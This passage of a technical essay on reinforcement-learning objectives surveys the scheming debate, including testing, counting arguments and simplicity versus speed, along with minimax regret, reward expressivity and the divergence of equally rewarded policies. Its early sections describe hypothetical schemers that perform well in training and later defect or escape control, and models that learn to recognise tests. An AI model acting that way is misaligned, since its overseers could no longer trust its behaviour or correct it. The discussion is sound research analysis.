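Developers usually test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the results. In the causal graph, this adds a second cause of influence in deployment, so maximising reward is no longer enough to gain that influence.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 training runs would produce 60 reward-seekers, 25 models with the intended motive, and 15 influence-seekers or schemers. An honest test catches nine in ten of the reward-seekers and none of the other models. Among the 46 models that pass, the share with the intended motive rises from 25 to 54 per cent, and the share of influence-seekers and schemers rises from 15 to 33 per cent. The test removes most of the reward-seekers, which are the easiest to detect, but there are still 15 influence-seekers or schemers for every 25 models with the intended motive.

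Training against the test may worsen that ratio. A reward-seeker that loses reward whenever it accepts an offer could learn to distrust offers, or to seek deployment rather than reward. Mallen and colleagues suspect that training too close to the evaluations made Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, somewhat better at recognising when it was being tested. According to Redwood Research, keeping the tests out of training does not fully solve the problem, because other changes to training can also teach a model to avoid notice. Developers who keep finding bad motives can release the model anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

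### The path to scheming

Testing can reduce the number of visible reward-seekers, but Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training produces schemers by default. He assumes that training eventually becomes so varied that a model can do well only if it understands exactly what its developers want. He then compares three models that have this understanding, using an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to obey the text, which he studies closely. Blaise Pascal has other interests but follows it because he doesn't want to go to hell.

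Hubinger asks how gradient descent could reach each of them from a model with crude early goals, such as moving right in CoinRun.

- For a model like Jesus, training would have to perfect the early goals before the model learned that it was in training. He thinks this unlikely, because refining a nearly correct goal brings little extra reward, while learning about the world brings a lot.
- For a model like Luther, training would have to replace the early goals with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. Every slight error in the pointer costs reward, and correcting them all could take many steps. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but sometimes it follows a person.
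- For a model like Pascal, training only has to extend an early goal into the long term. The model can then work out for itself that it should do well in training, so the goal needs no further correction.

This comparison depends heavily on the order of events. Pretraining helps the argument by giving a language model a detailed understanding of the world before it has settled goals. But it also gives the model concepts such as helpfulness, and if developers make these prominent, training may need only small changes to produce a model like Luther. Scheming could also be harder to produce than it looks. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether gradient descent could turn a non-schemer into a schemer through small changes that each increase reward. A long-term goal brings no extra reward until the model also connects it with doing well in training.

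### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for models trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks, if the models pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation and are somewhat more capable than people. One of his main reasons is the variety of goals that lead to scheming. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a non-schemer has to want the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these could give it a reason to collect coins now.

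Carlsmith relies on what he calls a hazy counting argument: scheming deserves substantial probability because there are many ways to become a schemer and no strong reason to rule it out. He rejects the strict version, which treats every model that earns high reward as equally likely and so gives schemers nearly all the probability. Training may favour one kind of motive over another, however many versions of each exist, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may eat it even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

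He also shows that selection can quickly overcome a large difference in the number of possible goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each alternative, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the schemers' numerical advantage, and a large training run may contain over a million steps. But this works only if schemers perform worse in some respect. If both kinds of model earn exactly the same reward, selection on reward will not remove the schemers.

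Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both the strict and the hazy argument, because similar reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. For example, suppose a network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet networks trained on the examples do generalise. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions do exist, but ordinary training almost never finds them.

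Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Schemers get nearly all the probability if one counts individual goals, but a quarter if one counts the four kinds of model that Carlsmith compares. Belrose and Pope also deny that a trained network has a definite inner goal to count. A frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, and Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about which it is really after. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

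Hubinger and others reply in the comments that the count should cover settings of the weights rather than functions or goals. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so such a count correctly predicts that networks generalise. To see what it could imply about motives, suppose that a thousand long-term goals would lead to scheming, that each takes ten more bits to specify than wanting reward does, and that each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Scheming would then be about as probable as reward-seeking. With five extra bits per goal, it would be about 31 times as probable, and with 20, about a thousandth as probable.

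A critic in the same discussion objects that the weights now determine the conclusion and the counting contributes nothing. This is largely right, because although the number of goals matters, the conclusion can go either way until someone specifies the weights. The same critic points out that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue it, although many stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter answers that the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme, whereas for a capable schemer every long-term goal fits the training data. The addition example has a similar limitation, because a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new problems of the same kind, but a schemer would answer them correctly. Belrose and Pope therefore show that a uniform count is a bad guide, but they do not show which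 motives a realistic measure would favour.

### Simplicity and speed

One attempt to weight the motives uses simplicity. In the version that Carlsmith attributes to Hubinger, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world knowledge, planning method and goal. If models differ only in their goals, a schemer has an advantage because it can have the simplest long-term goal available.

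Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. All the models need to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer can save parameters only in specifying which concept is its goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, each can have a 50-bit address. With one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

Whether a difference of 50 parameters matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, the difference is negligible. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that needs 50 more bits is about 10^15 times less likely. The local learning coefficient would be a better measure of simplicity than a count of parameters.

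If training favoured simplicity very strongly and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could reply that training makes frequently used concepts easier to adopt as goals, but that effect would also favour gold coins and reward, the goals of non-schemers.

Speed counts against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that doing well now serves its later goal and keep checking for a chance to defect. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. With the length penalty of 0.0003 per token mentioned earlier, 20 extra tokens would lower the reward for each answer by 0.006. In the bandit comparison above, a difference of that size would turn even odds into 100 to one against the schemer after about 770 updates. A schemer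 that had learned to do well by habit could avoid most of this disadvantage. Speed may favour mixtures most of all, because a narrow habit needs no reasoning about reward or deployment.

Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. This argument is weaker for models that reason in writing, since they can spread a long chain over many tokens. Belrose and Pope also note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape.

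### When means become ends

A schemer might also lose its original goal. If doing well in training always serves that goal, the model never needs to check whether seeking reward still helps. The circuitry for that check may decay from disuse, leaving a model that seeks reward or influence for its own sake. Redwood Research considers this a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers.

Reward alone would not remove unused reasoning, because removing it doesn't change how much reward the model earns. Something else would have to remove it, such as regularisation, random drift or a preference for simplicity. The mouse experiment in the previous section slightly supports this possibility, since the estimated complexity of the final policy slowly fell while its behaviour hardly changed. But a schemer that keeps looking for opportunities to defect is still using the reasoning that might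 otherwise be removed.

Many accounts of scheming assume that a model can protect its goals from change by doing well in training. Carlsmith doubts that this would work, because training continues to adjust the weights of a model that is doing well. The model's long-term goal could drift without affecting its behaviour, and a model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

### What selection can predict

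The model makes some useful predictions without settling these questions. If developers reward an AI for each step of its work that looks sensible to them, and not for the final result, motives aimed at the result weaken because achieving it no longer brings reward. But according to Mallen and colleagues, this does not change how strongly training favours schemers, which will do whatever the developers reward. The model also predicts that the intended motive will do better if developers repair the reward, and that reward-seekers will become rarer if developers reject AIs that accept bad offers.

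It doesn't predict which of the three families training will produce. Mallen and colleagues compare selection to the evidence in Bayesian inference, where the final probabilities also depend on the prior. More selection should eventually outweigh the habits of the pretrained model, but it can't settle a choice between motives that always lead to the same behaviour. Researchers have not measured the priors that would settle it, which is partly why Carlsmith's estimate for scheming can be 250 times as high as Belrose and Pope's. (The two estimates also concern somewhat different systems.)

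The model can fail even where motives differ in reward, because its graph describes a typical episode rather than the whole course of training. If developers catch and penalise a crude hack early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded, so the more rewarding motive never gains influence. Motives could also change after training. Redwood Research suspects that a fitness-seeker with a slight interest in the long term would give that interest more weight as it reflected on its goals, because an AI that wants reward now has little reason to make sure it still wants reward later.

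## The view that missing properties belong in the objective

If selecting on reward can't distinguish between motives that earn the same reward, developers can select for something besides expected return. On this view, the robot in the grid breaks the vase because its designers left the vase out of the objective, and they should put it in. Researchers have proposed many additions to expected return, and each breaks some of the ties between policies with equal expected return but leaves others.

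### Rewards before the long run

The oldest of these repairs concerns tasks that never end. Researchers often judge such tasks by the average reward per step, also called the gain:

g(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T ], as T grows without limit

Any finite number of rewards has no effect on this limit, which *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) describes as an important limitation of the criterion.

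Suppose one policy earns 3 on its first step, another earns 0, and both earn 2 on every later step. Both have a gain, or long-run average reward per step, of 2. This example is simplified from one in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025). The policies differ in their bias, which is found by subtracting the gain from each reward and adding up the results. The bias is 3 − 2 = 1 for the first policy and 0 − 2 = −2 for the second. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

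Policies can tie on bias too. Once the robot in the grid reaches cell 9, it stays there at zero reward, so every policy has a gain of zero, even one that drives into the wall forever. The bias is then the undiscounted total reward, which is 1 for every policy that reaches the goal, however long it takes. The next criterion in the series uses the negative of each state's bias as its reward. Each step before the goal then subtracts 1, so a shortest route from cell 1 scores −4 and a route with two extra moves scores −6.

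Blackwell optimality requires a policy to be optimal at every level of this series. Equivalently, the policy must be optimal from every state at all discount factors above some threshold below one. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one such policy, according to *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). The grid has 16 such policies, the same ones that are optimal from every state at γ = 0.9, and half of them break the vase. Blackwell optimality therefore stops the robot from wasting time, but it can't add a preference that the reward function doesn't contain.

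These criteria are also sensitive to small differences in reward, which is a problem when a program has to estimate the rewards from data. If the second policy above earned 2.01 per step in the long run, it would make up its poor start after about 300 steps and be the only one of the two that is Blackwell optimal. No finite amount of data can show that the long-run difference is exactly zero. Boone and Tuynman propose an algorithm that treats near ties as ties, with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulates. Its probability of error falls to zero, but they prove that no such algorithm can certify its answer in finite time unless exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman conditions for average reward.

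### Risk and constraints

Expected return also does not depend on how much the return varies. A sure return of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 both have an expected return of 1. One risk-averse objective averages a concave function of the return, whose slope decreases as the return grows. With the square root, the sure return scores 1 and the gamble scores (0 + 1.41)/2, or about 0.71. Another common measure averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst half, the sure return averages 1 and the gamble averages 0.

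Risk aversion can even outweigh a difference in expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain return of 5 with a gamble that has an even chance of returning 11 or 0. If a return of c is worth c − 0.02c², the certain return is worth 4.5 and the gamble 4.29, although the gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5.

A risk-sensitive objective controls how much risk a policy takes, but it can't distinguish between policies whose returns have the same distribution. All six shortest routes in the grid return 0.729 with certainty, so every risk measure ranks them equally.

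In a task with a single decision, designers can produce risk aversion by editing the reward, for example by changing a reward of 2 to 1.41. Skalse and Abate prove that this doesn't work in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the attitude to risk is the same under both. Editing the reward fails roughly because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, while an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. Risk aversion therefore usually requires a different objective and a training algorithm that can optimise it.

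A constraint limits a separate quantity, called a cost. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the vase's cell, and its designers allow an expected cost of zero. The best policies then take 1-2-3-6-9 or 1-4-7-8-9, and the vase survives, but the constraint doesn't determine which of the two routes the robot takes. If the designers allow an expected cost of 0.1, the robot may break the vase in up to a tenth of its runs, and a policy that breaks it that often scores the same under the objective as one that never does.

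In the grid, a small penalty for entering cell 5 would also save the vase. But when the best policy under a constraint has to mix actions, no penalty can fully replace the constraint. Suppose action A has a return of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a return of 0.5 and no cost, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.2. The best policy takes A a fifth of the time and has an expected return of 0.6. If the designers instead subtract λ from the return for each unit of cost, the optimal policy always takes A when λ is below 0.5 and always takes B when it is above. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two is optimal.

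A limit on expected cost still does not determine in which situations the cost occurs. For example, a policy would satisfy this constraint if it were safe in four of five equally common kinds of situation and always took A in the fifth.

### Entropy and diversity

The entropy bonus, introduced earlier as a way to make the policy respond more smoothly to changes in reward, also breaks ties between policies with the same expected return. If two actions both have a return of 1 and the temperature is 0.1, a policy that always takes the same action scores 1, while one that takes each action half the time scores about 1.07 and is the only optimal policy.

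But a unique optimal policy may not be the one the designers want, and in the grid it breaks the vase in most runs. The optimal policy also depends on how the designers list the actions. If two buttons open the left door, one button opens the right door, and all three earn the same reward, the optimal policy presses each button a third of the time and so opens the left door twice as often as the right. With a KL penalty towards the starting model, it would instead press the buttons in the same proportions as that model.

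Diversity search looks for several good policies instead of one. It trains them together, requires each to have nearly the highest return, and adds a score for how much they differ, such as the distance between their occupancy measures. Suppose two robots must both take shortest routes and share as few moves as possible. Five pairs of routes share no moves. In one pair both robots spare the vase, in two pairs one robot breaks it, and in the other two both break it. All five pairs are equally diverse by this measure, so the search might never find a robot that spares the vase. The designers could give extra weight to differences in cell 5, but only if they already knew that the vase mattered. Even if the search finds a careful robot, someone still has to choose it from the set.

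### Minimax expected regret

To put a penalty on the vase's cell, designers have to know in advance what could go wrong. Minimax expected regret is meant for cases where they have the right reward but don't know which wrong goal the agent might learn. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study it with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, much like the mouse described earlier. A level is an arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the right behaviour on most training levels. A level is distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can do badly there on the true goal.

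Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. The expected return in training of a mouse that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. If 90 per cent of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the mouse loses 0.8 on each, its expected return in deployment is 0.72 below the best possible.

The first theorem in the paper covers any training process that gets within some tolerance ε of the best expected return. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no more than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. The theorem shows that training could produce this policy. Whether it would depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their model. The theorem concerns policies with nearly equal expected returns, because training that reached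 the exact optimum would rule out a mouse that ignored the cheese on even 1 per cent of levels.

The minimax objective adds an adversary that chooses how often each level occurs. With Λ for the adversary's choice and G for expected regret, the objective is

min over π of ( max over Λ of G(π, Λ) )

The mouse that always goes to the corner has little regret on the original training levels. But the adversary can present only distinguishing levels, where the mouse's regret is 0.8, and this produces a strong training signal to change the policy.

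The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. A policy that can see which level it is in can be optimal on each level separately. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε, whichever levels the adversary chooses.
3. The levels met in deployment are one of the choices open to the adversary, provided they come from the same set of levels. The policy's expected return in deployment is therefore within ε of the best possible.

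The adversary can also choose the same level every time, so the bound holds on each level separately. This is much stronger than the earlier bounds on average regret.

An adversary that minimised return would give a weaker guarantee than one that maximised regret. Suppose the best possible return is 0.1 on one level and 1 on another. A policy that gets 0.1 on both has the best possible worst-case return, although its regret on the second level is 0.9.

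The guarantee rests on several idealised assumptions. The policy must see the whole level, or the bound grows by the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve without seeing it. The adversary must find the worst levels, and the bound weakens in proportion to how far it falls short. Developers must be able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward on those levels must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. This limitation is serious because an adversary that searches for regret under a faulty reward will train the policy to exploit the fault more reliably.

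### How well regret-based training worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in small mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse could learn to value keys for their own sake and waste time collecting extra keys on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

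The researchers compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, with prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which keep a store of levels on which the policy seems to have high regret. Prioritised level replay can store only levels it has drawn from the original distribution, while ACCEL also makes small changes to its stored levels. All three methods updated the policy with PPO. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the original distribution from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with additional runs at zero and 100 per cent, and measured how well the final policies did on distinguishing levels.

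Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key tasks until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10 per cent. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best results came from ACCEL when given the exact maximum return for each level, which the researchers calculated with a graph algorithm. This version was robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested.

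Developers will rarely know the exact maximum return, so the more practical estimate of regret takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts its current average. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well on that level. Suppose the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and now earns 1 every time. The estimated regret is zero, while the true regret is 2. This kind of underestimate seems to have occurred in the key task, where the agent rarely got a high return by chance on levels with few chests. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training. As in the bandit whose better arm was almost never tried, training couldn't correct the mistake because the agent had too little experience of the better outcome.

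Misgeneralisation also remained when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversaries seldom found one to store. When the original distribution contained none, prioritised replay could not find any. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation, but only in versions whose edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems get better at finding or inventing rare, high-regret situations. This is plausible where a program can generate the situations and check the result, as with mazes. It is less clear how to do this for a language model that gives advice, because nobody can list the possible situations or calculate the best achievable return.

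Minimax regret has no effect on exact ties. All six shortest routes in the grid have zero regret, so it doesn't protect the vase.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

Some tasks are beyond any ordinary reward function, even if the designers know exactly what they want. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and always lights either a red or a blue lamp in each. Its designers want different colours in the two rooms but don't mind which room gets which. The robot's choices don't affect where it goes, so its return is an amount that depends on the colour in the first room plus an amount that depends on the colour in the second. It follows that

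J(red, blue) + J(blue, red) = J(red, red) + J(blue, blue)

If both of the acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the two unacceptable ones must have it as well.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example of this kind to prove that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function makes exactly those policies optimal. Another of their examples is a robot that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and nearly every setting they tried included sets that no reward function could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

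This problem doesn't arise for a single deterministic policy, because some reward function always makes that policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate note. But designers who could write down the policy would have little need for reinforcement learning to find it.

The designers could get around some of these limits. If the state recorded the colour of the previous lamp, they could reward a change of colour. They could also use two reward functions, one that counts red lamps and one that counts blue, and require at least one lamp of each colour. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

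Combining several rewards into one number loses this advantage. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, so does a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward function therefore cannot, for example, rank policies by whichever of two rewards they do worse on, unless one reward never gives a higher expected return than the other.

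Skalse and Abate also consider tasks that depend on what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. In any particular environment, designers could replace this requirement with an ordinary reward by listing every state from which return is impossible, but no single ordinary reward function works in all environments. Objectives of this kind are attractive because they can cover harms that nobody listed. If the robot has to keep the room in a condition it could restore, breaking a vase violates the requirement even if the designers never thought about vases. But the same requirement would forbid a cooking robot to crack an egg, so the designers would still have to decide which irreversible changes are acceptable.

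*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives by which rankings of policies each can express. It finds that none of the practical ones is the most expressive overall. Average reward, for instance, can't separate policies that differ only early on, but it can express some rankings that discounted reward can't. An objective that applies a threshold to the expected return can favour policies that reach some outcome at least half the time and rank all such policies equally. An objective that scores each run separately and averages the scores can't do this. The most general formalisms can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect, without having tested it, that nobody could optimise them in practice.

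### Properties nobody wrote down

Subramani and colleagues prove that even several rewards together can't rank two policies that differ only in states neither visits. The 256 deterministic policies that follow the same route through the grid therefore remain tied under any risk measure, cost constraint or entropy bonus that depends only on what happens during runs from cell 1. Designers can break these ties by starting some runs in other cells, and an adversary that chooses new levels in effect does the same. Both methods work by extending the training, and they help only in situations that the designers or the adversary can produce.

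A policy can also misgeneralise from the added terms, just as it can from the original reward. Suppose the designers add a penalty for breaking the vase, and the vase is always on cell 5 during training. A robot that avoids vases and a robot that avoids cell 5 both satisfy the new objective. If someone later moves the vase to cell 3, the second robot may drive over it. Moving the vase during training would distinguish the two, but the designers would have to think of doing so, or a program that generates levels for them would have to produce that variation.

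Scheming is harder to address in this way. A schemer that could recognise generated levels would do well on all of them, so its regret in training would be close to zero. The minimax guarantee covers deployment only if the levels the policy meets there belong to the set the adversary chooses from. Developers can't easily include a real chance to escape human control in that set, because they can't safely let a model take one to penalise it.

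## How much policies with the same return differ

The ties that remain after developers add terms to the objective matter only if the tied policies differ in ways people care about. This depends partly on the task, since some tasks allow many good solutions and others allow few. It also depends on training. In the grid, 1,536 deterministic policies are optimal from the start, but if every training run produced the same one, the other 1,535 would make no practical difference. To study either factor, researchers need ways to describe policies by more than their scores.

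### Describing a policy beyond its score

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 about the Rashomon effect, in which several models describe the same data equally well. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of the term in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A problem may have many near-optimal solutions, these solutions may disagree about individual cases, and solutions that agree about a case may rely on different features of it.

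Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, compare two policies by the distance between their occupancy measures. They rescale each measure so that its entries sum to one, then take half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. The distance is 0 when the measures are identical and 1 when no entry is positive in both.

In the grid with γ = 0.9, the routes 1-2-3-6-9 and 1-2-5-6-9 are 0.171 apart. The routes 1-2-3-6-9 and 1-4-7-8-9 share no moves and are 0.344 apart. They aren't 1 apart because both robots spend the rest of their discounted time in cell 9. Both routes in the more distant pair leave the vase intact, but in the closer pair, 1-2-5-6-9 breaks it. The distance doesn't reflect which differences matter, because it treats all moves alike.

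A small distance still limits how much two policies can differ in return under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. Because return is linear in occupancy, policies at distance d differ in return by at most d/(1−γ). But like the bounds on regret, this guarantee concerns averages. A robot that fails completely in one run in a thousand is within a distance of 0.001 of a robot that never fails. Occupancy also doesn't capture how the policies would behave in states that neither reaches.

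Comparing whole runs can reveal patterns that occupancy measures don't capture. Suppose the robot that lights a red or blue lamp in each of two rooms has a memory. One version tosses a coin at the start of a run to decide which room gets red and which gets blue, then keeps to that choice throughout. Another version tosses a new coin for every lamp. On average, both use each colour half the time in each room, so their occupancy measures are equal, but only the first always lights different colours in the two rooms.

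In a small environment, a model checker can compute the Markov chain that a policy induces, which consists of every state the policy can reach and the probability of each next state. The chain shows even very rare differences between policies without memory. It can miss a difference between two actions that have the same effects, and it too leaves out states the policy can't reach. To compare policies in those states, researchers need held-out probes, which are tests in situations that training didn't contain, such as starting the robot in cell 7. Probes can distinguish policies that behaved identically in training, but only if the policies differ in a situation that someone thought to test.

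Measures of goal-directedness assess how well a proposed goal accounts for a policy's choices. A simple version compares the guess that the robot chooses evenly among the moves that are best for reaching cell 9 with the guess that it chooses evenly among all four moves. The route 1-2-3-6-9 is 64 times as likely under the first guess as under the second, but 1-2-5-6-9 is only 32 times as likely. The two routes are equally direct, and the second scores lower only because cell 5 has two best moves and cell 3 has one. Such a measure also cannot distinguish between two goals that make the same moves best.

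### Inside a maze-solving network

All these methods study the network without looking inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right, which is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

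In about 5,000 mazes, researchers recorded which way the mouse went at the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. Three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The choice therefore depends on the situation. The mouse is more likely to go for the cheese when it is visually close, even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it.

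About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels whose high activations track the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affect behaviour by representing where the cheese is, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They could also often send the mouse to a particular spot in the maze by raising a single corresponding activation out of the layer's 32,768.

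Unlike any score, the method shows that the network has separate machinery for finding cheese, which it sometimes overrides. But the account is incomplete. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Subtracting a pattern of activations associated with cheese made the mouse less likely to seek cheese, but adding the same pattern didn't make it more likely to.

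The method is also hard to use for comparing policies, because channel 55 in one network may not correspond to channel 55 in another. Mini and colleagues compared behaviour across more than a dozen networks, each trained with a different region where the cheese could appear, and found mostly the same dependence on visual distance. This suggests that these networks generalise in some of the same ways even when their training mazes differ.

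### How many good alternatives a task allows

Shihab and colleagues measure the size of the set of near-optimal policies by counting the groups of similar occupancy measures needed to cover it, then taking the base-2 logarithm of that count. An empty six-by-six grid has 252 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, or about 8 bits. Many of these routes are very different. For example, only 16 share at least half their moves with the route that follows the top edge and then the right-hand edge, including that route itself. Even in a large set, it can be easy to identify the robot's policy, since watching ten moves reveals its route here, but it becomes very slow if each policy differs from the others only in its own rarely visited state.

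In most tasks, policies with the same return can differ less than they can in an empty grid. *What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding policies that are nearly as good as the optimum but take visibly different paths. It was tested on Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten grid with holes in the ice, where the agent slips sideways on one step in ten.

1. Solve the original task, which gives the optimal value V* of every state.
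2. Choose a corridor, a chain of square regions that begins at the start. Train a policy on a modified task in which leaving the corridor ends the run with nothing, and reaching its far end earns the V* of the state reached there.
3. Keep the corridor if the policy's value in the modified task is at least a chosen fraction of the original optimum, such as 0.99. Otherwise discard it, along with every longer corridor that begins with it.
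4. In the real task, follow the new policy until it leaves the corridor or reaches the end, then switch to the original optimal policy.

The combined policy does at least as well in the real task as the corridor policy does in the modified one, because rewards are never negative. A robot that slips out of the corridor can still earn something in the real task by following the optimal policy, but it earns nothing in the modified one.

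With corridors of five regions and a threshold of 99 per cent of the optimum, the method found a single option. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent produced a second, which differed in several states and sent more runs towards the bottom left. In 500 test runs, the robot completed the second corridor 72.6 per cent of the time and the first 48.6 per cent of the time, although the second is also shorter. A user who cared about predictability might prefer the second option despite its lower return.

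On Frozen Lake, unlike on the empty grid, requiring nearly optimal return largely determines the path. But this result is for one small map, and policies that differ within a corridor count as the same option. The number of options also depends on how close to optimal the return must be, so any claim that near-optimal policies are alike needs to include that threshold.

### What repeated training produces

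A task may allow many good policies even if training nearly always finds the same one. To test whether training finds different policies, researchers usually repeat it with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance events, and keep everything else fixed.

The best-known study of this kind concerns supervised learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy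 on the pixelated ones.

Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree about particular images. Two copies gave different answers to 16 per cent of the ordinary test images, and to 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Yet the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points.

A larger and more accurate classifier, pretrained on about 300 million other images, showed the same pattern less strongly. Its copies disagreed on 6 per cent of ordinary images and 25 per cent of ObjectNet images. The copies all started from one pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training, so completely separate networks might differ more.

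In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which actions the policy tries, and so what data it learns from. Researchers have long known that some seeds lead to much higher returns than others. To measure how much equally rewarded policies differ, one therefore has to select runs with the same return before comparing their behaviour. Otherwise, the comparison could include differences between runs that learned the task and runs that failed to.

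Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in the rewards used to train language models. These rewards often come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed. They trained each network five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. At the largest size, accuracy in rating helpfulness averaged 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

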